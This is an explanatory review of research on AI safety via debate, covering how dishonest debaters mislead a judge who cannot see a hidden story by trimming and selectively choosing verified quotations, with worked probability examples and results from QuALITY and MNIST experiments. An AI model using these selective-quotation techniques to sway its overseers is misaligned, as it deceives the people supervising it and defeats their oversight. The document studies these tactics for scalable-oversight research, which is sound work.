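# Selective use of verified quotations in debates where the judge cannot read the passage

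## What a verified quotation proves to a judge who cannot read the passage

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the arguments and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Honesty should be the better strategy if developers reward the winner and lying is harder than refuting a lie.

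Many of the early tests of debate used reading comprehension. The debaters read a story that the judge never sees (the hidden passage) and quote from it to support their case. Software compares each quotation with the story and marks exact matches, so the judge can trust that those words are in the story. But a debater arguing for the wrong answer can also quote accurately, and can choose what to quote.

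The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when the raters cannot tell a true answer from a convincing one, this training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. The hope for debate is that an adversarial exchange brings out information that "may help a weaker judge" assess a stronger model's answer (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026).

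### Why researchers hide a text

An experiment on this needs a judge who is worse informed than the debaters and questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to get both. Michael and colleagues used fictional stories so that general knowledge would not help, and their judges started out close to ignorant, with an opening estimate between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

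Other kinds of gap between debaters and judge worked less well with the models of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 debate before a weaker model, Claude 2, with no hidden text, and the debates did not improve the judge's answers. A judge who lacks the story has to use what the debaters provide, but Khan and colleagues note that a judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge.

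Hiding the passage from the judge is somewhat artificial, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They expect the long-run gap between people and AI to include reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge as well as access to documents. More recent work studies those gaps directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of scientific and technological questions before lay people and less capable models, with no privileged text. Without verified quotations, such a design cannot show how debaters exploit them. The hidden passage is a poor model of superhuman reasoning but a fairly good one of the common situation in which someone must rely on extracts from a document too long to read. Khan and colleagues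 expect useful forms of debate to rest on verifiable evidence such as quotations from trusted sources. If they are right, those debates will also face the problem of selective quotation.

### The QuALITY dataset

Nearly all of the hidden-passage experiments draw their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test whether language models could understand long documents. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words each. Most of the texts are short stories from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s.

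Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. A writer read the whole text, then wrote ten questions with four options each, and earned a bonus for questions that were difficult but had a clear answer. To measure difficulty, the researchers gave each question to five people who saw the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to answer after it disappeared. Another three or five people read the text without a time limit. If most of the timed readers chose wrongly and the untimed readers agreed on the right answer, the question went into the hard subset, which contains 3,360 questions, almost exactly half of the total. On a sample of these hard questions, the majority vote of new readers with unlimited time was right 89.1% of the time.

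An example appears in *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark for models that read long texts. The question is why a character called Syme accepted a mission with another character, Tate. The correct option is that he expected to collect a reward along the way. The wrong options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life and jumped at the adventure. One can easily imagine dialogue in the story that would support any of the four.

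*L-Eval* found that most QuALITY questions could be solved by extracting paragraphs. When Pang and colleagues asked unhurried readers how much context they needed to answer questions in the hard subset, the readers said at least a long paragraph or two 81% of the time, and a third of the text or more 26% of the time. These findings are compatible, since a single passage usually settles the question but is often longer than a debater can comfortably quote.

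Each question has four possible answers, but a debate needs only two, so experimenters pair the correct answer with the "best distractor", the option that unhurried readers most often named as the best of the wrong ones. The debater assigned the correct answer is called the honest debater and the other the dishonest debater, though these names describe only the assignment. The label "best distractor" deserves a little caution, since readers agreed on it only weakly (a median of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some questions also had faulty answers, which *L-Eval* corrected or deleted in the portion it reused. To guard against bad questions, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

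Khan and colleagues explain that long stories suit debate because many lines can make the best distractor look true, so the dishonest debater keeps arguing. Models trained to be honest tend to concede when told to defend a hopeless answer, which makes the judge's task trivial. The length of the stories also allows quotation that is "potentially" deceptive. The experiments are therefore a demanding test of selective quotation, but their error rates come from questions that researchers picked for having a tempting wrong answer, and would probably overstate the danger for ordinary questions.

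### The naive judge and the consultant

One of the two comparison conditions that recur in this literature is the naive judge, who sees only the question and the two answers, with no arguments or excerpts. Kenton and colleagues call this baseline "QA without article". It shows how accurate a judge can be by guessing. When the judge is a model, it can also expose contamination, because the Gutenberg stories are public and may have been in the model's training data.

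In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Experimenters assign this consultant the wrong answer half the time, and the judge does not know when. Michael and colleagues designed the condition as a worst case of training on human ratings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that deciding whether to accept one model's answer has the same structure as a consultancy. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because a real assistant would not argue for the wrong answer half the time.

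Consultancy is useful for studying quotation because it removes the only person besides the consultant who has read the story. Khan and colleagues describe the judge's difficulty. If the judge asks the consultant for evidence on the other side and receives none, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is withholding it.

### What certification leaves open

When a quotation is verified, the judge knows that its words occur in the passage, in that order. This rules out one kind of deceit. Khan and colleagues note that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge with no access to the text would have no way to find out.

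A verified quotation proves to the judge only that the quoted words appear in the passage. It does not establish who is speaking, whether the speaker is lying, joking or mistaken, when in the plot the words come, or whether a later page contradicts them. It also does not show that the debater's explanation of the excerpt, which usually sits right beside it, is correct. An interface can restore some of this context. Michael and colleagues listed the quotations for the judge in the order in which they appear in the story, which helps the judge follow the sequence but does not show what happens between them.

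An invented example shows two ways to mislead within these limits. Suppose the question is whether a captain trusts her navigator, Orlo, and the story contains these two sentences:

> The captain said she would trust Orlo with the ship, if only he would stop lying to her. That night she changed the lock on the chart room so that his key no longer fitted.

A debater who wants the answer "yes" can quote "The captain said she would trust Orlo with the ship" and stop at the comma. This is trimming, which means cutting an excerpt so that it omits words that would change its meaning. The debater can also leave out the second sentence altogether. This is selection, which means choosing which true excerpts to show. Excerpts that are trimmed or selected in this way all pass the check.

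A judge can ask how a trimmed sentence ends, but cannot ask about an omitted fact without knowing it exists. Selecting quotations is not always misconduct, because even an honest debater cannot show everything. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that language models can influence people's decisions by choosing what to reveal, without deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense.

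### How far a picked quotation should move the judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, illustrates the problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. A "clever arguer" is trying to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to make false statements but allows omissions. Each statement is, on its own, valid evidence for the diamond. But if you update on each one as though you had come across it yourself, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can persuade you of almost anything.

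A judge who cannot read the passage can account for selective quotation by treating the debater's choice of quotation as part of the evidence. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains the reasoning with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door and reveals a goat. If the host always opens a losing door that the contestant did not pick, the original door still wins only one time in three, so the contestant should switch. The odds depend on the host's rule for opening doors as well as on the goat. Giving the two remaining doors even chances is an example of what the paper calls naive conditioning, which uses a space of possibilities that leaves the rule out.

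The same correction applies to quotations, and a calculation with made-up numbers shows how large it is. Twenty passages in a story bear on whether answer A is true. Each passage independently has a 0.3 chance of favouring A if A is true, and a 0.1 chance if A is false. The judge starts out thinking A is 50% likely to be true.

Suppose first that somebody draws one passage at random and it favours A. With even starting odds, the judge's new probability is the chance of that result if A is true, divided by the sum of its chances under both possibilities:

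0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75

The judge should move to 75%.

Now suppose an advocate for A reads all twenty passages and shows the judge one that favours A. The judge learns only that at least one of them favours A.

- If A is true, the chance that all twenty passages fail to favour it is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. The advocate finds something 99.9% of the time.
- If A is false, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.122. The advocate still finds something 87.8% of the time.

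The judge's new probability is therefore

0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.878) = 0.532

or about 53%. The excerpt could be the same in both cases, down to the comma, and equally well certified. A judge who goes to 75% on the advocate's excerpt has made the mistake that selection exploits.

Asking for more quotations can restore some of the lost force. If the judge asks for five different favourable passages and the advocate produces them, the judge can be about 95% confident that A is true, because an advocate has at least five such passages 76% of the time when A is true and only 4% of the time when it is false. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* similarly argues that when both sides have plenty of evidence whatever the truth, an advocate must produce a good deal of it before a listener should change their mind much. The quote budget, which limits how much of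 the passage a debater may show, stops the debaters from revealing the whole story and so keeps the judge a non-expert. But a tight budget also prevents the judge from seeing which side would have run out of quotations.

The calculation changes if an opponent can also choose what to quote. Suppose each passage has a 0.3 chance of favouring the rival answer, B, if B is true and a 0.1 chance if A is true, and that no passage favours both answers. If each side shows one excerpt, the judge returns to exactly 50%, since that outcome is equally likely whichever answer is true. If A's advocate shows one and B's advocate can find none, the judge should be more than 99% sure of A, but when A is true this happens only about 12% of the time. Adding an opponent therefore usually does no more than cancel the first advocate's undeserved advantage.

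Economists have found more encouraging results for some contests of this sort. In a model described in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), the parties to a lawsuit bear a cost for the evidence they present, and the jurors naively read it as if nobody had picked it. As long as each side presents something, the verdict is the same as if the jurors had known everything. The illustration above does not reach that result, partly because it treats all favourable passages as equally strong and allows no replies.

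In an actual debate, the opponent can answer an excerpt by finishing the captain's sentence or quoting the line about the lock. An excerpt that has survived such a reply deserves more weight than one that nobody with access to the story has examined. Michael and colleagues suggest something similar about debaters' claims, which they think gain credibility when an equally informed opponent fails to refute them. How much credibility depends on the opponent's skill, because the judge cannot tell from the transcript whether the opponent overlooked a contrary passage or there was none to find. The judge in a real debate also lacks the figures that made the earlier calculation possible. Grünwald and Halpern concede that the relevant probabilities are not always clear once the calculation accounts for how the evidence was chosen, and a judge who has never seen the story must guess how many passages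 there were to choose from.

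## Choosing which true evidence to show, before the passage was hidden (1986–2022)

### Advocates who can withhold but not lie

Economists studied advocates who select from true facts decades before anyone proposed debate for AI. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the examples of a doctor who may earn more if the patient chooses a particular treatment, an academic who would not fabricate results but can present them selectively, and a lobbyist who hides an unfavourable analysis. In models of such advocates, the decision maker can trust any fact presented, so the advocate can only choose which facts to withhold. A debater choosing among verified quotations is in the same position, but can also mislead in the explanation around a quotation.

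Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between such advocates brings out all the relevant information, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1986. They found that a decision maker may not need competition if they think strategically and know what the relevant variables are and what the advocates want. In a made-up example, a seller has a certificate that grades a product from 1 to 10, and the buyer assumes that any seller who doesn't show the certificate has a 1. Every seller with a higher grade then does better by showing it, so the buyer always learns the grade.

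The buyer can be this suspicious because the buyer knows that the certificate exists. A judge who has never seen the story doesn't know what to ask for. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough either when decision makers are poorly informed or unsophisticated. But they also found that if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. This exception suits debate, because two debaters competing for one prize have completely opposed interests, and each has a reason to show any fact that the other would rather hide.

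This is reassuring only if the opponent finds the fact and has room to show it, and neither is certain in a debate over a long story with a quote budget. Later economic work also found cases where competition between experts does not help the decision maker. According to *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, a decision maker may prefer to hear only one biased expert even when another with the opposite bias is available. The experts in that model must first invest in finding information. This is less of a concern for debaters, who already have the story but still have to search it.

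### Why a limit on evidence causes mistakes

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, modelled a debate in which the debaters cannot show everything. A listener must choose between two outcomes. Five independent, equally weighted facts each favour one outcome or the other, and the right decision is the one that at least three of them favour. Both debaters know all five facts and the listener knows none. The debaters cannot lie, and each may present only facts that favour their own side. The listener can hear only two facts in total.

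Without the two-fact limit, the problem would be trivial, because the listener could ask one debater to show three favourable facts and decide for that debater if they did. With the limit, a debater who has exactly two favourable facts looks the same as one who has three, four or five. The format and the listener's rule determine how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts lead to a wrong decision.

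| Format | Rule | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One debater shows two facts | Any two will do | 10 |
| One debater shows two facts | Both must come from facts 1, 2 and 3, or they must be facts 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Each debater shows one fact, at the same time | Best possible | 5 |
| One debater shows a fact, then the other replies | Best possible | 3 |

The second rule improves on the first because the listener decides in advance which evidence will count. A debater with three favourable facts always has two in the same group, while a debater with only two often does not, and loses. The same reasoning applies to an earlier model by Fishman and Hagerty, described by Glazer and Rubinstein, in which a single speaker may reveal one of several equally informative signals. The listener does best to rank the signals beforehand and infer from the speaker's choice that every signal higher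 on the list was unfavourable.

Under the best rule for a debate with a reply, the listener also draws conclusions from what a debater leaves out. In Glazer and Rubinstein's version, only fact 2 is an adequate answer to fact 1. If the first debater shows fact 1 and the second replies with fact 3, the listener infers that fact 2 must favour the first debater, since the second would otherwise have used it. The first debater now has two facts and needs only one of the remaining two, so the chance that this debater is right is 75%. Had the reply been fact 2, the chance would have been 20%, even though both replies provide the same amount of direct evidence.

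People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had declined in Bangkok. The students could answer with equally good evidence from Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City, and half of them chose Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of a second group chose Brussels. The nearest city is no more relevant to the question than the others, but a debater who skips it seems to concede that it supports the opponent.

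A judge can apply some of this reasoning to quotations. If one debater quotes a scene and the other replies from a different chapter, the judge can suspect that the rest of the scene did not support the reply. But a story does not come with a numbered list of facts, and a cruder rule leads to considerably more mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein found that if the listener can distinguish only "Far East" from "not Far East" cities, the best debate with a reply results in seven mistakes, while requiring a single speaker to produce two cities from the same group results in four. Adding a second debater therefore does not guarantee fewer errors when the judge has only a rough idea of what a good answer would look like.

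Another format in the same paper eliminates the mistakes. The first debater names three facts as favourable without proving any of them, and the second wins by showing that one of them is not. A debater with fewer than three favourable facts has to lie about at least one. The opponent knows which claims are false and chooses which one to disprove, so the debate needs only one piece of proof. Glazer and Rubinstein set this format aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments, but the original proposal for AI debate relies on much the same idea.

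### The pixel game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted to test how a weak judge could supervise much stronger debaters. Because the AI systems of the time were mostly weaker than people, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more" and gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Hiding the passage from the judge comes from this substitution. They also wrote that debate works only if whatever the debaters reveal from the hidden material cannot be a lie, a condition that quotation checks later helped to meet.

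Their one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters see an image of a digit, but the judge does not. One debater names the digit truthfully and the other names a false one. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, up to a total of four or six, and may reveal only pixels that belong to the pen stroke. Neither debater can misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one can choose pixels that make a 4 look like a 9.

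The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge during the search, which made them close to ideal players. The judge picked whichever of the two announced digits it rated more likely.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change the lie | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
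|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures give the judge's accuracy with random pixels and the honest debater's win rate in the debates. The judge did much better when the debaters selected the true evidence than when it was selected at random, even though one debater was trying to deceive the judge. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one wrong digit in advance. A liar who could choose any wrong digit during the game was much harder to beat. With four pixels and the first move, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the time against such a liar. In QuALITY debates, the dishonest debater is committed to an assigned answer but can still change its story about the quotations.

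The comparison with random pixels does not show how well the judge would do if a single player chose all the pixels. That condition, the equivalent of consultancy, is needed to measure how much the opponent contributes.

In most of the lies that succeeded, the player passed off some other digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues blame the rule that players may show only pen-stroke pixels, which prevents an honest player from refuting an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Quotation has the same weakness, because a debater cannot quote the absence of something from a story.

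Irving and colleagues also built a website for human debaters, where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in ordinary language about which it is. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. They argue that one pixel is enough because debaters can use it as a threat. If the honest debater claims that a certain point is the cat's green eye, the liar has to say that it is something else, perhaps a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green above or below it. The two continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel. A debater who knows that the opponent has made a false claim about a pixel can reveal it and win, so declining to reveal it amounts to agreement. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which models such debates formally, similarly describes debate as eventually narrowing to an easily verifiable claim.

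Irving and colleagues played this version only informally, and reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play. They suggested a similar game with Wikipedia pages and a budget of one word. Players can always narrow a dispute over a photograph to one pixel, but they may not be able to narrow a dispute over what a character meant to one word.

### Sentences picked to persuade

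The next step was to choose evidence from text. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built "evidence agents", programs that pick sentences from a passage to support an assigned answer. The agents wrote no arguments, so the experiment isolates the effect of selection.

The passages came from RACE and DREAM, two datasets of English exams for Chinese students. Perez and colleagues first trained a model, the judge, to answer the exam questions. An agent then looked for the sentence that would most raise the judge's probability for the agent's answer when shown in place of the passage. Some agents tested every sentence on the judge. Others learned to predict how the judge's answer would change, which didn't require knowing the correct answers. Most of the models were versions of BERT, an early language model far weaker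 than those used today.

Perez and colleagues then showed people a question, its answer options and one sentence that an agent had chosen to support one of the options. On RACE, where each question has four options, people who saw no sentence chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. After seeing one sentence from the best agent, they chose the agent's answer 74.6% of the time if it was right and 31.1% if it was wrong. A single true sentence roughly doubled the chance of picking a particular wrong answer. Sentences selected by people did about as well, at 75.1% and 30.4%.

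A RACE passage about the dangers of fire shows how this can happen. The question is what causes many big fires, and the answer in the passage is carelessness. Two of the other options, cigarettes and fires that start by themselves, also have some support, because the passage says that a lighted cigarette thrown from a car can start a fire and that fires sometimes start on their own. People chose an agent's answer when they saw only that agent's sentence, but they answered correctly when they saw all four agents' sentences together.

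Perez and colleagues conclude that people can answer questions from only about 20% of the text. With one sentence from each agent, people read 3.3 sentences on average and answered 73.2% of RACE questions correctly, compared with 82.3% when they read the full passage of about 18 sentences. On DREAM the figures were 83.8% and 93.0%.

It is less clear that competition between the agents is what helped readers. When a person with no answer to defend picked out a similar number of sentences, readers scored 73.5% on RACE and 82.3% on DREAM, almost the same as with competing agents, one for each answer option. When a simple program chose sentences by matching them to the wording of the question, readers scored 79.1% on DREAM. They scored only 75.0% with one of the more powerful agents, apparently because it was better than a smaller version of itself at finding support for wrong answers and worse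 at finding support for right ones.

Some sentences persuaded the judge model without supporting the answers they favoured. For a question about the former name of a Chinese tower, two agents found sentences that moved the model towards the wrong names. People were less likely to be swayed by such sentences, and agents that learned to predict the judge seemed to find fewer of them than agents that searched by testing sentences on the judge.

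### Arguments and a 90-second look at the story

Exam passages are short, and the 2019 agents could not explain what they had selected. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used the much longer stories of QuALITY, with people in every role. They hired 14 professional writers, who read each story and argued for one of two answers to a question. An argument could run to 500 characters, with one to three supporting snippets of up to 250 characters each. Writers selected snippets by highlighting them in the story, so every snippet was a true excerpt.

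Writers did not know whether their answer was correct. Each time a judge chose it, they earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, which gave them good reason to make the wrong answers attractive. The resulting dataset contains 2,944 arguments about 112 stories.

One question asks what showed that a retired space pilot called Si was humble. The correct answer is that he did not expect people in a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who defended the wrong answer accurately quoted a line in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and presented this as a humble man's indifference to prestige, but wanting a better reward is poor evidence of humility.

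The judges were 194 online workers. They had unlimited time to read the question and the two answers, then 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both writers' snippets, and some saw the snippets and the arguments as well. Clicking a snippet took the judge to that place in the story. Three judges answered each question in each of these conditions. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for each method they had used to identify tempting wrong answers.

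| Why the wrong option was chosen | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed readers often picked it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers of the whole story named it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it again by 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues cautiously concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. Half of the snippets came from writers defending wrong answers, so the result resembles the one from the evidence agents. Excerpts picked by rival advocates helped the judge, probably because they pointed to the relevant part of a long text, but the advocates' explanations of those excerpts did not help.

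Each additional snippet made the judges 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported when they also saw arguments, and 2.8 points more likely when they did not. Favoring the answer with more snippets makes sense only if more can be found for true answers, but a writer who could search the whole story could generally find three for either side.

Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Judges who ignored the arguments were no more or less accurate than those who read them, but judges who read the snippets did better than those who did not. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was partly to blame, because the two writers had worked independently and neither could point out what was wrong with the other's case.

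### Adding a reply

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this a few months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers read the existing arguments and wrote counterarguments, adding further snippets if they wanted. To get better judges, the researchers also recruited 32 freelancers with strong written English and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes per judgment with the story open. They judged once after the first round of material and again after the counterarguments, on a scale that allowed them to abstain.

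The bonuses came in two versions. In one, it paid to abstain unless the judge was at least 60% sure, and in the other the threshold was 75%. The results after the second round were as follows.

| Bonus favours abstaining below | Material shown with the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
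| 75% | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The counterarguments made almost no difference. With the lower threshold, judges who saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counterarguments and 72.2% after them. Arguments made these judges more likely to be confidently wrong, but this effect disappeared when the stakes for a wrong answer rose. No difference in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. The study had so few judges that it could easily have missed a small benefit, though there is no sign of a large one.

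Poor writing does not seem to explain the failure. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10 according to whether they could think of a better one. The averages were all above 7, and slightly higher for the honest side. About 90% of the honest counterarguments and 85% of the dishonest ones clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to answer.

In one question put to the judges, the machine that runs an alien ship wants to deliver its human passengers unharmed. According to the correct answer, it is taking them to its masters, and according to the wrong one, to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same lines, in which the machine begs a passenger not to hurt himself because "My masters will be displeased". The honest writer, who defended the correct answer, took the lines at face value. The dishonest writer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives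 undamaged. In the second round, the dishonest writer quoted the phrase "like rabbits in a snare" as a sign of a trap, and the honest writer quoted the machine's assurance that the masters only wanted to question and examine the passengers.

The honest side's best point was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no snippet can show. The blank pixel posed the same problem. A judge with access to the story could search it for the term, but otherwise has to decide which writer to believe.

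Parrish and colleagues noticed two kinds of question. In some, one answer was plainly true and the other false. Honest writers relied on the facts, while dishonest writers took facts out of context or lied. This put the dishonest writers at a clear disadvantage. Other questions called for interpretation, for instance of a story's mood. Both answers could be defended, though one was better or more complete, and the two sides were about equally convincing. The researchers suspected that these interpretive questions make reading comprehension especially hard for debate.

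### Evidence spread over many weak quotations

Samuel Bowman, who led the group at New York University, had presented the first study in April 2022 in an AI Alignment Forum post, *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022). He called the result only a very slight reason to think that debate would be hard to use in practice. A reader asked whether a question with good arguments for both answers was simply a bad question. Bowman replied that one of the arguments was usually quite misleading, but that readers could not reliably tell which one within the time limit. He added that readers with unlimited time and no arguments usually got the questions right.

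Beth Barnes, who had earlier worked with Paul Christiano on debates about tricky physics problems, was more doubtful about this kind of task. She had tried debates on questions about a short story and concluded that they would not work robustly. Often the question was whether a passage implied something. People form such impressions from style and word choice without knowing exactly what in the text caused them, so a debater may be right and still have nothing decisive to quote.

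Barnes also described a problem that arises when the evidence for an answer is spread across many places, each providing only a little. An honest debater then has to claim something like "ten quotations weakly support this answer", estimate how strongly each one supports it, and show that they add up and do not merely repeat one another.

A limit on quotations makes this worse, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that each of ten independent quotations multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by 1.25, after the judge has allowed for selection. Starting from even odds, all ten would take the judge to about 90%. In the first Parrish study, a writer could attach at most three quotations to an argument. Three would take the judge to only 66%, and three equally strong quotations from the other side would cancel them. If all ten quotations repeat the same clue, the judge should go no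 higher than 56%, however many appear. The judge cannot tell independent clues from repeated ones without some understanding of the story.

Irving and colleagues had foreseen part of this and suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that the idea needed testing. The 2022 studies did not require writers to give such estimates.

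Christiano was more hopeful in the same discussion. He strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle the QuALITY questions, although they might become complicated, and said that researchers would learn something significant about debate or human reasoning from a failure. After the two-turn study also failed, Bowman wrote in an update that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with such tight limits on time and discussion.

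### Why the group hid the story

The group returned to QuALITY with a different judge. Bowman had originally wanted to find out whether people could answer hard questions about a text of some 5,000 words without spending the 20 minutes it takes to read. He used reading time as a stand-in for expertise. But judges who could skim the story for 90 seconds already got roughly two in three questions right, so the gap between judge and debaters was fairly narrow. Reading the arguments also left judges less time for the text. Parrish and colleagues admitted that the time limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked. In their pilot, giving judges 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference.

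Members of the group later listed the judge's access to the story and the limit of one or two turns as possible reasons for the null results. In the next study, Michael and colleagues therefore hid the story from the judge completely, which removed the need for a time limit, and let the judge respond to the debaters between turns. Later experiments, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), kept the story hidden.

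The change also removed a protection against misleading excerpts. In 2022 a judge who doubted a snippet could click on it and read the sentences on either side, which exposes most trimming. With the story hidden, only the opposing debater could supply that context, so the judge had to rely more on certified evidence. In a talk on the project, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker said the debaters' ability to present evidence is why training them to win does not immediately lead to deception and invented facts.

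## Human debaters and a fully hidden passage (2023)

In 2023 the New York University group found for the first time that debate helped judges answer QuALITY questions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the story was fully hidden from the judges, who could ask questions for as many rounds as they wanted. They picked the correct answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies.

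The researchers wanted the strongest debaters they could find to stand in for future AI systems. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument.

### How a session worked

The questions came from QuALITY's hard subset. The researchers kept only those that unhurried readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that one quotation would rarely settle the matter. A debate then went through these steps:

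1. The judge reads the question and the two answers and states a probability for each.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each has up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be certified quotation. The interface highlights the certified words in yellow.
3. The judge reads both statements and gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see. The judge then either ends the debate or asks questions and continues.
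4. If the debate continues, debater A replies and then debater B, within the same limits. The judge sees both replies at once and returns to step 3.

The judge has to wait for both replies because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs, and the delay would have revealed which debater was dishonest. Simultaneous openings force the dishonest debater to build a case before seeing the honest debater's. The judge asks questions because, in pilot sessions without them, debates often ended too early. Honest debaters overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who had not read the story.

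The average story had 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could show at most 1.8% of it in a round. Each debater's 250 characters come to about 45 words, much less than the paragraph or two that readers usually said they needed for hard questions.

For consultancy, the researchers doubled the limits to 1,500 characters and 500 quoted characters, so that the judge could receive as much text per round from one consultant as from two debaters.

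Judges received a score after each session:

log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge continues twice and stops at 90% for answer A. If A is correct, the score is log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or −0.25. If A is wrong, it is log₂(0.1) − 0.10, or −3.42. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1 either way.

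Under this formula, judges score best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. The penalty for continuing is small, so a judge who is 90% confident benefits from another round if they expect to reach 92%. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length, because the researchers did not want a losing debater to rush to finish. Everyone earned an hourly wage regardless of score, but leaderboards ranked them by their average scores.

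Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed that judges automatically vote against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule, since honest debaters can misread a story and a judge cannot always tell whether someone has lied. They instead asked judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges still tended to turn sharply against any debater they caught in an obvious lie.

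### Debate did better, by an uncertain margin

People judged all 413 sessions in the study. In some sessions, GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, served as the debaters or the consultant.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
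| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

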